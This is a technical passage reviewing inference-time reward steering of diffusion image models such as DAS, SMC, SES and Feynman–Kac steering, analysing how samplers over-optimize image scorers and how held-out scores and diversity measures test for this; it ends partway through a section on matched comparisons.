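$$w = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{m(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{\lambda_{t-1}\hat r(x_{t-1}) - \lambda_t \hat r(x_t)}{\alpha}\right)$$

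   where $p_\theta$ is the base model's step probability and $m$ is the proposal's.
3. **Resample if the weights are too uneven.** With normalized weights $W_n$, the effective sample size is $1/\sum_n W_n^2$. It equals the number of particles when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has all the weight. If it drops below a threshold, DAS resamples and resets the weights.

The four particles in the earlier sequential Monte Carlo example, with weights of 2.72, 1, 1 and 0.37, have an effective sample size of 2.7. Resampling only when necessary keeps more distinct particles, since each resampling step deletes some.

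The gradient shift comes from asking which proposal makes the weights vary least. The answer is the base step multiplied by $\exp(\lambda_{t-1}\hat r(x_{t-1})/\alpha)$. Nobody can sample from that directly, so Kim and colleagues replace $\hat r$ with a linear approximation, which turns the answer into the shifted Gaussian above. Write the proposed state as $x_{t-1} = \mu_\theta + \sigma_t^2 g_t + \sigma_t\epsilon$. The log of the weight is then

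$$\log w = \frac{\lambda_{t-1}\hat r(x_{t-1}) - \lambda_t \hat r(x_t)}{\alpha} - \sigma_t\, g_t\!\cdot\epsilon - \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\|g_t\|^2$$

If the look-ahead reward were exactly linear, the noise $\epsilon$ would cancel, and every particle proposed from the same state would receive the same weight.

The look-ahead terms cancel along each path, as in generic sequential Monte Carlo, so the schedule $\lambda_t$ does not change the final target. The schedule only affects how well a finite number of particles approximates that target, so any over-optimization that depends on the schedule must be a sampling error.

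The schedule printed in the paper is wrong. Both versions of the paper by Kim and colleagues give $\lambda_t = (1+\gamma)^t - 1$, but $t$ counts down from $T$ to 0 during sampling. With their settings, $\gamma = 0.008$ and $T = 100$, the factor would fall from 1.2 to 0. The schedule has to grow with the number of elapsed steps, $T-t$:

$$\lambda_t = \min\!\big(1,\ (1+\gamma)^{T-t} - 1\big)$$

With $\gamma = 0.008$, $\lambda_t$ reaches 1 after 87 steps, close to the 90 that Kim and colleagues mention. They say to choose $\gamma$ so that $(1+\gamma)^T \approx 1$, but that would leave $\lambda_t$ near zero throughout. The value of $(1+\gamma)^T$ should be about 2 or slightly more, and it is 2.2 at their own settings. Sampling in 50 steps would require $\gamma$ of about 0.014.

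### What the exactness theorem assumes

Let $\varphi$ be any bounded, continuous function of an image. The theorem says that the weighted average of $\varphi$ over the final particles converges to its average under $p_{tar}$ as the number of particles goes to infinity. It assumes that:

- the reward lies between 0 and some maximum $R$;
- the gradient of the look-ahead reward never exceeds some length $L$;
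- the states that the sampler can reach at each noise level form a bounded set.

Image scores satisfy the first assumption after adding a constant. The second is plausible unless $\alpha$ is extremely small. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the third is false because Gaussian noise can take any value. They argue that cutting off the far tails of the noise would satisfy it without changing the algorithm's behavior in practice, which seems right. In addition, the proof is for a simpler resampling scheme than the one in their code.

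These gaps are minor compared with the requirement for infinitely many particles. The theorem gives no guarantee for any fixed number, and Kim and colleagues used 16 particles in most experiments and 4 in some. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (2025) states that classical SMC needs both infinitely many particles and exact value estimates to be exact. With infinitely many particles, DAS does not need exact value estimates because its look-ahead terms cancel, but poor estimates mean it needs more particles to get close to the target.

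The accompanying theorem on tempering shows only that an upper bound on the estimation variance is never larger with tempering than without. This does not imply that tempering reduces the variance itself. Because $\lambda_t$ still reaches 1, the bound also keeps the factor of at least $e^{4R/\alpha}$ from the previous section, so the case for tempering depends on experiments.

### Too few particles and the choice of the final image

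Using few particles reduces exploitation when a sampler only selects among the base model's images. To see how, suppose we draw $K$ images from the three-type population and pick one with probability proportional to $e^{\beta r}$ at $\beta = 3$. This is the simplest finite sampler for the tilted target, and it becomes exact as $K$ grows. The last two columns show results for best-of-$K$, which returns the highest-reward image instead.

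| Images drawn | Exploits, weighted pick | Mean $u$, weighted pick | Exploits, highest reward | Mean $u$, highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4% | 5.51 | 4% | 5.59 |
| 16 | 13% | 5.72 | 15% | 6.10 |
| 64 | 35% | 5.19 | 47% | 5.10 |
| Unlimited | 58% | 4.42 | 100% | 3.00 |

With 16 draws, the weighted pick has higher quality than the base model's 5.18, while the exact target's quality is far lower. Exploits make up 1% of the base model's output, so 85% of batches of 16 contain none, and the sampler cannot pick one from those batches at any temperature. More draws bring the sampler closer to the target and, in this population, make the images worse. This fits Lee and colleagues' finding that extra search candidates can lower held-out scores.

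Returning the highest-reward particle increases exploitation and weakens the temperature's control over it. At the mild tilt $\beta = 1$, 6% of the exact target is exploits, and a weighted pick from 64 images is an exploit about as often, but the highest-reward image is an exploit 47% of the time. Returning the highest-reward image can still help when the sampler is well short of the target. With 16 draws at $\beta = 3$, it raised quality from 5.72 to 6.10.

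DAS outputs a set of weighted particles, and the theorem applies to weighted averages over that set. Just after resampling, the weights are nearly equal, so a weighted draw is close to a random pick from the surviving particles. Choosing the highest-scoring particle instead is another round of best-of-16 selection, which can add as much as 2.8 nats. Studies that report the best particle, as Karczewski and colleagues did for Feynman–Kac steering, therefore measure a stronger tilt than the temperature sets.

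Using few particles also reduces variety. Each resampling step copies some candidates and drops others, so the final particles of one run may share a single ancestor and look alike. Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) report in *Spectral Evolution Search* that the populations of particle methods on SDXL converged early and lost diversity. Keeping one image from each independent run avoids most of this loss.

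### The bias of the look-ahead reward

The look-ahead reward can be far from the value function that an exact sampler would use. Suppose that at $\alpha = 0.5$ a half-finished image has a 90% chance of becoming an ordinary snapshot with reward 5 and a 10% chance of becoming an exploit with reward 7. Expressed in reward points, its value is

$$0.5\,\log\!\big(0.9\,e^{5/0.5} + 0.1\,e^{7/0.5}\big) \approx 5.9$$

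The average reward is only 5.2, and the blurry average image probably scores even lower. An exact sampler would keep this state because it might become an exploit. A sampler that uses the look-ahead reward undervalues it, so its bias reduces hacking in this case.

The bias also makes early selection close to random. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, look-ahead scores were uniformly low for the first 15 of 40 steps. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) notes more generally that most partial trajectories reveal little about whether they will end in a high reward. When selection is based on noise, the sampler loses diversity and gains hardly any reward. A scorer that gave high scores to soft, blurry pictures could reverse the effect and favour states that lead to them, though careful weighting at later steps would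 partly correct this.

The bias is more dangerous when a sampler uses the gradient of the look-ahead reward. The reward model was trained on human ratings of finished images, so it learned little about the blurry averages that occur early in sampling, and its gradient there may not point toward images people would prefer.

### Reward gradients and images outside the base distribution

Selection can only choose among images that the base model proposes, while a gradient changes the proposals. Each guided step adds $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2\|g_t\|^2$ nats to the KL divergence between the guided and unguided denoising paths. A shift of length $\sigma_t$ at every step can therefore raise the KL divergence of the final images from the base model to as much as 50 nats over 100 steps, while a single selection among 16 particles can raise it to at most 2.8. Such a shift is also hard to notice because it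 is less than 1% of the length of the random noise in a step, which is about $128\,\sigma_t$ for the 16,384-dimensional latent image of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

In principle, the weights correct for this, because the factor $p_\theta/m$ lowers the weight of a particle that followed the gradient to a place the base model would rarely go. But if all 16 particles received nearly the same push, their weights are lowered by nearly the same factor, and normalization cancels it. With an enormous number of particles, a few would have drifted back by chance to places the base model reaches more often, and they would get larger weights, but among 16 there is probably no such particle. Reward gradients are therefore the source of sampling error most likely to increase hacking, and adding a handful of particles does not fix it.

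Some evidence from other methods is consistent with this. In the comparison by Karczewski and colleagues, gradient guidance raised the LAION score far more than the MUSIQ score. Lee and colleagues list both brittle reward-model gradients and the mode-seeking KL as causes of over-optimization in fine-tuning.

### The tempering ablation

Kim and colleagues tested how much the schedule matters by steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 toward the aesthetic score, with ImageReward as the held-out reward and between 1 and 32 particles. They compared four settings:

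- no tempering, with $\lambda_t = 1$ from the start;
- $\gamma = 0.008$, which phases the reward in over about 90 steps;
- $\gamma = 0.024$, which phases it in over about 30 steps;
- adaptive tempering, which at each step raises $\lambda$ as far as a target effective sample size allows.

Without tempering, SMC over-optimized even with 32 particles and ended with a low ImageReward. With any of the three tempered schedules, 4 or 8 particles were enough for both a high aesthetic score and a high ImageReward. Tempering also kept half-finished images closer to the region that latents normally occupy, which Kim and colleagues take as a sign of fewer out-of-distribution images.

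If all four settings use the same $\alpha$ and end at $\lambda_0 = 1$, they share the same exact target, so the difference between them must come from sampling error. This is good evidence that a poor sampler can cause reward hacking by itself. It is not evidence that the tilted target is safe, because the tempered runs with 4 to 8 particles are also far from that target.

The formulas suggest why the untempered sampler fails. With $\lambda_T = 1$, it weights the starting noise by $\exp(\hat r(x_T)/\alpha)$, so it selects particles by the score of an image predicted from pure noise. At the $\alpha = 0.01$ that DAS uses elsewhere for the aesthetic score, a meaningless difference of 0.1 in that score multiplies a weight by about 22,000. Nearly all the weight would land on one particle, which would explain why 32 particles did not help. The untempered sampler also applies the full reward gradient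 in the early steps, where the predicted image is blurriest and $\sigma_t$ is largest.

Tempering also weakens the push overall, which could be a simpler explanation. Averaged over 100 steps, $\lambda_t$ is about 0.52 for $\gamma = 0.008$ and 0.84 for $\gamma = 0.024$. At step 10, the slower schedule applies 8% of the full push and the faster one 27%. The faster schedule still scored well while keeping most of the push overall, so the strength of the push in the early steps seems to matter more than the total.

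The published pseudocode for adaptive tempering prevents $\lambda$ from exceeding 1 but does not force it to reach 1 by the last step. A run that ended at $\lambda = 0.5$ would target a tilt with temperature $2\alpha$, which is milder than the user asked for and less prone to reward hacking.

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues ran plain SMC, without gradients or tempering, using up to 128 particles, with PickScore as the target reward and HPSv2 as the held-out reward. Plain SMC used extra compute better than best-of-n, and DAS beat both methods on both scores. Kim and colleagues describe no over-optimization for plain SMC, which fits the view that early gradients cause most of the over-optimization in the untempered sampler. The comparison is imperfect, though, because PickScore and HPSv2 share a backbone and the target reward differs from the one in the ablation.

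### Gradient-based search over the starting noise

Gradients can cause reward hacking even when the sampler is unchanged. With a sampler that adds no fresh noise, direct noise optimization (DNO) can search for starting noise that leads to a high score by following the scorer's gradient back through the sampler. It includes a penalty meant to keep the noise statistically plausible.

Ye and colleagues ran DNO on SDXL with PickScore as the target and published four example images at successive stages. Over 30 optimization steps, the images' average PickScore rose from 22.7 to 26.0, but unnatural noise patterns appeared in their fine texture and they became visibly worse despite the penalty. For comparison, best-of-200 on SDXL reached an average PickScore of 23.8 in their main experiment, which used other prompts.

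They argue that scorers are oversensitive to fine texture, so the steepest way to raise the score is to add patterns that people cannot interpret or even see. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a classifier, work the same way. The evidence is limited to a few examples that they chose while proposing a competing method, and they report no held-out rewards for DNO. The examples do show that PickScore can rise while an image is obviously damaged.

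Their own method, SES, avoids gradients and searches only over the coarse structure of the starting noise:

1. Draw random starting noise and use a wavelet transform to split it into coarse and fine parts. Freeze the fine part.
2. Draw 10 candidates for the coarse part from a Gaussian, generate an image from each, and score the images.
3. Keep the 5 best candidates found so far and refit the Gaussian to them.
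4. Repeat until the budget runs out, then draw the final coarse part from the fitted Gaussian.

For SDXL, this reduces the search from 65,536 numbers to 256. Ye and colleagues justify the restriction with an approximate calculation of how a disturbance in the starting noise affects the image. The effect falls off as $\|\omega\|^{-b/2}$, where $\omega$ is spatial frequency and $b$ describes how quickly the power of clean latents falls with frequency. They measured $b \approx 1.29$ for SDXL latents, so a disturbance at eight times the frequency has about a quarter of the effect. In tests over 100 prompts, the effect declined as predicted.

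The restriction also improved the search. On SDXL with the aesthetic score as target, searching the coarse part reached 6.49, compared with 5.96 for searching all the noise and 5.84 for searching only the fine part.

Ye and colleagues claim that freezing the fine part of the noise prevents the high-frequency perturbations behind this kind of hacking. That is plausible for texture patterns, but the coarse part controls layout and content, so a search over it can easily find a change of composition such as the cat portrait with no dog. SES restricts the directions in which the noise can move, but it has no KL penalty to limit how far it moves.

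Five experiments checked for reward hacking. Each targeted one of CLIPScore, PickScore, HPSv2, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, and measured the other four. SES led on the target and generally did better than the competing methods on the other scores. This suggests that its gains are not specific to one scorer, although four of the five scorers use CLIP. The bar charts compare methods at only one point, so they cannot show whether the held-out scores start to fall as the search continues. This matters because SES's aesthetic score was still rising at a budget of 1,000 images. The comparison did not include DNO.

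### Samplers without gradients at equal budgets

*Spectral Evolution Search* also compares gradient-free samplers more fairly, giving every method 200 scored images per prompt. Ye and colleagues finished each candidate image before scoring it, which avoided the look-ahead bias. Their SMC used 8 particles and the base model's own steps as proposals. Each column in the table is a separate experiment with that column's score as the target.

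| Method | Aesthetic, SDXL | PickScore, SDXL | ImageReward, SDXL | Aesthetic, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.22 | 21.16 | −0.14 | 6.19 |
| Best-of-200 | 6.35 | 23.77 | 1.54 | 6.80 |
| SMC | 6.36 | 23.59 | 1.40 | – |
| Demon | 6.34 | 23.82 | 1.48 | – |
| SES | 6.55 | 23.97 | 1.62 | 7.03 |

*Training-free Diffusion Model Alignment with Sampling Demons* (Yeh, Lee and Chen, 2024) introduces Demon, which draws several candidate noises at each denoising step, scores where each leads, and combines them into one noise that favours high reward. It needs only scores, so it also works with non-differentiable judges such as vision-language models or people. Yeh and colleagues report that it significantly improves average aesthetic scores. In Ye and colleagues' test on SDXL, Demon with four candidates at each of 50 steps matched best-of-200 to within the spread between random seeds.

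SMC also matched best-of-200 on the aesthetic score and did slightly worse on PickScore and ImageReward. By the best-of-$n$ formula, 200 draws correspond to a KL divergence of about 4.3 nats, so the table is no evidence that these samplers reach the extreme tilts implied by a small $\alpha$. They probably tilt less and so have less room to exploit the scorer.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, SMC without gradients raised the aesthetic score by 1.03 points, from 5.16 to 6.19, and beat SES, which reached 6.11. DAS gained 1.82 points on the same base model in Lee and colleagues' tests, using fewer particles than the number of images in this budget. Their prompts were simpler, so the two gains are not directly comparable, but the reward gradient probably accounts for much of the difference. The gradient is also the part of DAS most likely to push images outside the base model's distribution, so the held-out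 scores test whether tempering limits this effect.

Ye and colleagues ran two newer models, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, with samplers that add no fresh noise. SMC and Demon need that noise, so they have no results for FLUX.1-dev. Both models start from higher aesthetic scores than SDXL. SES raised Qwen-Image from 5.93 to 6.95 and FLUX.1-dev from 6.19 to 7.03, around the top of the scorer's usual range. The scorer's accuracy there is hard to judge because few of the images that people rated look like the ones a search returns.

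## Scores on rewards that were not steered toward

Researchers usually check a gain in the target reward by scoring the images with held-out rewards. If steering toward PickScore also raises ImageReward, the images have probably improved. If ImageReward falls, the method is probably exploiting PickScore. Kim and colleagues support their claim that DAS avoids over-optimization mainly with this test and two measures of diversity.

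### How the test works

Let $h(x)$ be a held-out score. By the same derivation as for true quality, exact tilting changes its mean at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[h] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(h,r)$$

Suppose $h$ and $r$ are jointly Gaussian over the base model's images, with standard deviations $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_r$ and correlation $\rho$. The gains in their means, $\Delta h$ and $\Delta r$, then satisfy

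$$\frac{\Delta h}{\sigma_h} = \rho\,\frac{\Delta r}{\sigma_r}$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, a gain of two standard deviations in the target reward brings a gain of one standard deviation in the held-out score, so a smaller held-out gain is normal. The warning sign is a held-out score that rises under weak steering, then flattens or drops while the target reward keeps climbing. Detecting this pattern requires results at several steering strengths.

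For diversity, Kim and colleagues use truncated CLIP entropy (TCE) and average LPIPS distance. TCE turns each image into a CLIP vector, computes the covariance matrix of the vectors and keeps its $K$ largest eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ (which have nothing to do with the tempering schedule):

$$\mathrm{TCE} = \tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log(2\pi e\,\lambda_k)$$

This is the entropy of a Gaussian with those variances, so it is high when the images' content varies in many directions. The LPIPS distance depends more on layout, colour and texture. Neither measure distinguishes varied good images from varied damaged ones.

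### DAS against fine-tuning and guidance

The main benchmark uses Stable Diffusion 1.5. Kim and colleagues steered toward the aesthetic score with animal names as prompts, and toward PickScore with prompts from HPD v2, the dataset behind HPSv2. They trained the fine-tuned models on some prompts from each source and used others for evaluation. The held-out rewards were HPSv2 and ImageReward.

The fine-tuning baselines were DDPO, TDPO, and AlignProp with and without a KL penalty. The PickScore comparison also included Diffusion-DPO, which fine-tunes on people's choices in the Pick-a-Pic dataset without using a reward model. The other three baselines, DPS, FreeDoM, and MPGD, guide each denoising step with the gradient of the look-ahead reward. FreeDoM also goes back and repeats some steps, and MPGD tries to keep partly denoised images in the region where the base model works well.

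Kim and colleagues plot target reward against each of the other measures. Fine-tuned models mostly had high target rewards, low diversity and weak held-out scores. The guidance methods kept their diversity and held-out scores but raised the target reward only slightly. DAS did well on both the target reward and the other measures, whichever of the two rewards was the target.

The guidance results depend on the strength used for each method. Kim and colleagues scaled the guidance to match classifier guidance and multiplied it by published constants, 0.2 for FreeDoM and 15 for MPGD, but they searched for the best temperature for DAS. The plots therefore don't show how guidance would affect the held-out scores if it reached the same target reward as DAS. In the ImageNet experiments by Karczewski and colleagues, stronger DPS guidance raised the target aesthetic score far more than it raised MUSIQ,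 a predictor that does not use CLIP.

Kim and colleagues give exact figures for steering toward PickScore on two base models. For SDXL, DAS used only four particles.

| Measure | SD 1.5 | SD 1.5 with DAS | SDXL | SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | SDXL with DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore (target) | 0.220 | 0.256 | 0.225 | 0.23 | 0.255 |
| HPSv2 | 0.284 | 0.303 | 0.285 | 0.29 | 0.306 |
| ImageReward | 0.41 | 1.06 | 0.82 | 1.24 | 1.40 |
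| TCE | 46.0 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 46.7 | 46.1 |
| LPIPS distance | 0.662 | 0.647 | 0.568 | 0.61 | 0.608 |

These gains are large. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, HPSv2 rises by 1.9 points, on the scale where scores are about 28. This is about two fifths of the gap between the weakest and strongest generators in the HPSv2 benchmark's animation category. Stable Diffusion 1.5 with DAS also beats unsteered SDXL, a much larger model, on all three preference scores. Diversity barely changes on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and rises slightly on SDXL.

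In the Diffusion-DPO column, fine-tuning SDXL on people's choices raised ImageReward by 0.42 but left PickScore unchanged to two decimal places. ImageReward may simply be easy to raise on SDXL, which would make DAS's gain of 0.58 there less impressive than it looks.

Kim and colleagues tested DAS on mixtures of the aesthetic score and CLIPScore. They compared it with models made by blending the weights of two models, each fine-tuned on one score, and with a model fine-tuned on the equal mixture. DAS achieved the best combinations of the two scores. Both scores are targets at most mixture weights, so this experiment tests how well DAS balances two rewards and provides little evidence about held-out quality.

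### Steering with 1,024 scored images

In many applications every score costs money because a person or a laboratory test provides it. Kim and colleagues simulated this by allowing each method only 1,024 queries to the aesthetic predictor. Their method proposes images, receives their scores, and trains a small network on CLIP vectors, called a surrogate, to predict the score. It then steers toward a high predicted score plus a bonus for uncertainty, and repeats the cycle. One version estimates the uncertainty with a linear model (UCB) and the other with an ensemble (Bootstrap).

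The competing method, SEIKO, fine-tunes the diffusion model in each round. It penalizes KL divergence from the base model with weight $\alpha$ and from its own previous model with weight $\eta$. If $s(x)$ is the surrogate's score plus the bonus, round $i$ aims at

$$p_i(x) \;\propto\; p_{i-1}(x)^{\frac{\eta}{\alpha+\eta}}\; p_{pre}(x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\eta}}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{s(x)}{\alpha+\eta}\right)$$

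Let $d_i = \log(p_i/p_{pre})$. Up to a constant, $d_i = (\eta\,d_{i-1} + s)/(\alpha+\eta)$. If $s$ stopped changing, $d_i$ would converge to $s/\alpha$, and the model's distribution would be proportional to $p_{pre}\exp(s/\alpha)$. DAS samples directly from that distribution in every round, so the two methods have the same eventual target when they use the same $\alpha$.

| Measure | SEIKO-UCB | DAS-UCB | SEIKO-Bootstrap | DAS-Bootstrap |
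|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (target) | 6.88 | 6.77 | 6.51 | 6.73 |
| HPSv2 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| ImageReward | −0.31 | 1.25 | −1.01 | 1.27 |
| TCE | 38.5 | 41.1 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| LPIPS distance | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

This is probably the strongest evidence in the DAS paper. DAS-Bootstrap beats SEIKO-Bootstrap on every measure, including the target reward, so SEIKO's lower ImageReward cannot be merely the result of optimizing the target harder. In Lee and colleagues' tests, which used similar animal prompts, unsteered Stable Diffusion 1.5 had an ImageReward of 0.90. Relative to that baseline, SEIKO lowered ImageReward and DAS raised it.

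The true reward was easy for the surrogate to learn, though, because it is a linear function of a CLIP vector and the surrogate also takes CLIP vectors as input. 1,024 scores may therefore be enough to fit it closely. A reward that depends on something CLIP represents poorly would leave more errors in the surrogate for the samplers to exploit.

Another experiment used a reward unrelated to human preference, the negative size in kilobytes of the image after JPEG compression. Images that compress to small files have plain backgrounds and little texture. DAS cannot differentiate this reward, so it used a surrogate with 4,096 queries. DAS raised the reward from −116 to −71, while DDPO reached −84. CLIPScore was 0.26 for all three models, so optimizing for compression did not measurably reduce prompt-matching. Diversity fell as measured by LPIPS distance, from 0.66 to 0.62 for both methods, but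 rose as measured by TCE, from 39.8 to 41.1 for DDPO and 43.4 for DAS.

### More particles

Kim and colleagues ran a scaling experiment with PickScore as the target and HPSv2 held out, repeatedly doubling the number of particles from 1 to 128. DAS beat plain SMC and best-of-$n$ on both scores and needed less compute to reach a given score. Best-of-$n$ improved little beyond a certain compute budget. With one particle there is nothing to select, so best-of-$n$ and plain SMC return ordinary images from the base model. DAS with one particle is tempered gradient guidance, so any lead it has there comes from the gradient alone.

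This run comes closer than the others to the repeated measurements that the test needs, but it varies how well the sampler approximates a fixed target while the temperature stays the same. HPSv2 could still start to fall at a lower $\alpha$. In the tempering ablation, by contrast, the held-out ImageReward stayed low without tempering, even at 32 particles.

### Errors that scorers share

A held-out score is also a flawed scorer. Write it as true quality plus an error, $h = u + (h-u)$. Then

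$$\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(h,r) = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(u,r) + \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(h-u,\,r)$$

The last term is the bias of the test, which is zero when the held-out scorer's errors are unrelated to the target reward on the steered images and positive when both scorers overrate the same images.

Suppose a second scorer grades the three-type population correctly, except that it gives exploits 6 instead of 3. It shares most of the target scorer's error on exploits.

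| $\beta$ | Mean target reward | Mean held-out score | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.12 | 5.21 | 5.18 |
| 1 | 5.34 | 5.50 | 5.32 |
| 2 | 5.84 | 5.93 | 5.18 |
| 3 | 6.45 | 6.16 | 4.42 |
| 5 | 6.93 | 6.06 | 3.26 |

At $\beta = 3$, both scores rise substantially, so a researcher would conclude that the images had improved, although exploits make up 58% of the output. The held-out score eventually falls, but only by 0.1 points and long after quality has collapsed.

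The scorers in the DAS benchmark may share errors. PickScore and HPSv2 both use a CLIP backbone, so HPSv2's rise from 0.284 to 0.303 is weaker evidence of improvement than ImageReward's rise from 0.41 to 1.06. But ImageReward was also trained on human choices between generated images. If people tend to pick the glossier image and forgive a missing object, all three scorers will have learned the same preference. TCE also uses CLIP, so it may miss kinds of repetition that CLIP does not represent.

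Averaging several scorers reduces these errors only partly. If each of $m$ scorers has error variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair of errors has correlation $c$, the average has error variance

$$\sigma^2\left(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\right)$$

With $c = 0.5$, four scorers leave 62.5% of the variance of one, and no number of scorers can bring it below 50%.

### Verifier hacking

Besides sharing errors, image scorers have the weakness that they grade each image separately. Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) demonstrate the effect of this in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, using photographs from the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Their sampler adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise determines the image. They used best-of-$n$, drawing many starting noises and keeping the image that a scorer, which they call a verifier, rated highest.

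The verifiers tested had different amounts of information about the final evaluation, which used two metrics. The Inception Score is high when another network classifies the images confidently and the classes vary. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the statistics of the generated images with those of real photographs. A verifier that used FID itself, picking images that brought the whole set's statistics closer to the real ones, improved FID substantially as the budget grew.

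In the more realistic case, the verifier was a classifier built on CLIP or DINO, and it picked the image that looked most like its class. The Inception Score still rose, but the chosen images became less varied, and with enough compute they collapsed onto a few modes. Ma and colleagues call this verifier hacking. It happens because the classifier's scores, though correct for each image, don't reward variety.

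They attribute part of the problem to random search, which can search all possible starting noises and quickly find samples the verifier overrates. Their alternative, zero-order search, starts from one random noise, tries several nearby ones, moves to the best and repeats. They expect it to overfit the verifier less because each move is small. They also tried following the verifier's true gradient, but on ImageNet it had no significant advantage and took more compute.

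Ma and colleagues searched with several verifiers in turn for text-to-image models. According to *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025), these were CLIPScore, the aesthetic predictor, ImageReward, and vision-language models such as Gemini 1.5 Flash. They found that each verifier has its own biases and that no combination of verifier and search algorithm was best for every task. They also used an ensemble to limit overfitting to any one verifier, and they report that its gains carried over well across benchmarks. CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor both use CLIP, so their errors are probably not independent.

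### Checking prompts with an object detector

GenEval avoids some of these problems. Its prompts specify objects, counts, colours and positions, such as a vase below a plant. An object detector checks whether these appear in the image, and a CLIP model classifies the colours. The score is the share of images that get everything right. GenEval would fail the glowing cat with no dog, but because it doesn't measure beauty, it would pass an ugly picture of both.

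In *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) steered toward ImageReward with their Feynman–Kac method and tested the results on GenEval. With three particles, steered Stable Diffusion 2.1 (0.8 billion parameters) beat a fine-tuned SDXL (2.6 billion) on GenEval using less compute. They report that two particles were enough to outperform fine-tuned models on prompt fidelity, and that four also beat them on aesthetic quality. Steering a fine-tuned model improved it further.

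This is good evidence that steering toward ImageReward also improves prompt matching at low particle counts. But in their image examples, Singhal and colleagues show the highest-reward particle, so the steered image is chosen from several samples while a fine-tuned model generates only one. Some of the gain may come from ordinary best-of-$n$ selection.

A 2026 comparison by Richard Lee Kim and colleagues (a different group from the one that built DAS) helps to separate the two. They steered toward ImageReward with four candidates and reported the candidate with the highest ImageReward. At selected steps, their own method, Best-of-N Guidance, pulls the other candidates toward the one with the best look-ahead reward. The results below use a 100-step sampler that adds fresh noise.

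| Base model | Method | ImageReward (target) | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | Best-of-4 | 0.742 | 0.284 | 0.525 |
| SD 1.5 | Feynman–Kac steering | 0.826 | 0.286 | 0.529 |
| SD 1.5 | Best-of-N Guidance | 0.894 | 0.286 | 0.555 |
| SDXL | Best-of-4 | 1.228 | 0.290 | 0.634 |
| SDXL | Feynman–Kac steering | 1.264 | 0.290 | 0.631 |
| SDXL | Best-of-N Guidance | 1.259 | 0.290 | 0.648 |

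Feynman–Kac steering raised ImageReward above best-of-4 on both models, but GenEval scores barely changed. GenEval has 553 prompts, so if each score rests on one image per prompt, its standard error is about 0.02 and most of these differences could be due to chance. The higher ImageReward therefore came with no measurable gain or loss in prompt matching. With a 50-step DDIM-type sampler, which normally adds no fresh noise, Feynman–Kac steering had a lower ImageReward than best-of-$n$ at both three and four candidates, probably because copies of a resampled particle stay identical without fresh noise.

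For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the same group also averaged the scores over all four candidates, which removes the effect of picking the best one at the end.

| Method | ImageReward (target) | CLIPScore | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.001 | 0.271 | 0.426 |
| Universal guidance | 0.326 | 0.262 | 0.355 |
| DATE | 0.364 | 0.274 | 0.438 |
| LiDAR | 0.384 | 0.278 | 0.478 |
| Best-of-N Guidance | 0.506 | 0.280 | 0.511 |

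Universal guidance, which follows the scorer's gradient, raised ImageReward by 0.33 but lowered both held-out scores, which is reward over-optimization without any training. DATE also uses gradients, but it adjusts the representation of the prompt, and GenEval rose slightly. LiDAR and Best-of-N Guidance use no gradients, and they reached higher ImageReward scores and much higher GenEval scores. A higher target reward therefore did not mean more exploitation here, and gradient guidance of the image did the most harm. This agrees with the earlier finding that reward gradients are the riskiest part of a practical sampler.

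When Kim and colleagues steered toward HPSv2 instead, the average ImageReward, CLIPScore and GenEval scores all rose, with GenEval going from 0.427 to 0.487. But when they picked the best of four images, their method scored about the same as plain best-of-4, with 0.288 against 0.287 on HPSv2 and 0.514 against 0.517 on GenEval.

### Comparing methods at equal target reward

A method that barely raises the target reward will rarely lower the held-out scores, so a fair comparison has to hold the target reward fixed. Lee and colleagues' results include one such comparison. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DAS and the fine-tuning method DRaFT both reached an aesthetic score of 7.22, but DAS had a much higher ImageReward (1.07 against 0.19) and more varied images.

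The identity for the KL-regularized objective explains what such a comparison isolates. Take any distribution $p$ and choose the tilt $p_\beta$ that has the same mean target reward. The reward terms cancel, and

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{pre}) = \mathrm{KL}(p_\beta\,\|\,p_{pre}) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_\beta)$$

Among all distributions with the same expected target reward, the tilt has the smallest KL divergence from the base model. Any other method's extra divergence from the base model equals its divergence from the tilt. A comparison at equal target reward therefore measures how well each method approximates the tilt. It doesn't measure the harm from the tilt itself, which a flawed reward can cause even when sampling is exact.

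Among distributions with the same mean reward, the one closest to the base model does not always have the best images. In the three-type population, the tilt with $\beta \approx 2.23$ matches the mean reward of best-of-16 and has a smaller KL divergence (1.23 nats against 1.48), but its mean quality is lower (5.05 against 6.10).

Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Explore or Converge?*, turned matched comparison into a protocol. They trained seven fine-tuning methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 until each had an aesthetic score near 6.0, and only then measured 12 other metrics, covering preference, fidelity, diversity and image detail. Their own method, SGPO, adds to DDPO a different reward for each stage of denoising:

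- in the noisy early steps, it rewards moving away from the starting noise;
- in the middle steps, it applies the target reward plus a bonus for varied predictions that improve the match to the prompt;
- in the last steps, it penalizes distance from the base model's output for the same prompt.

The table gives seven of the metrics. FID is apparently measured against the base model's own images, since the base model has no FID entry.

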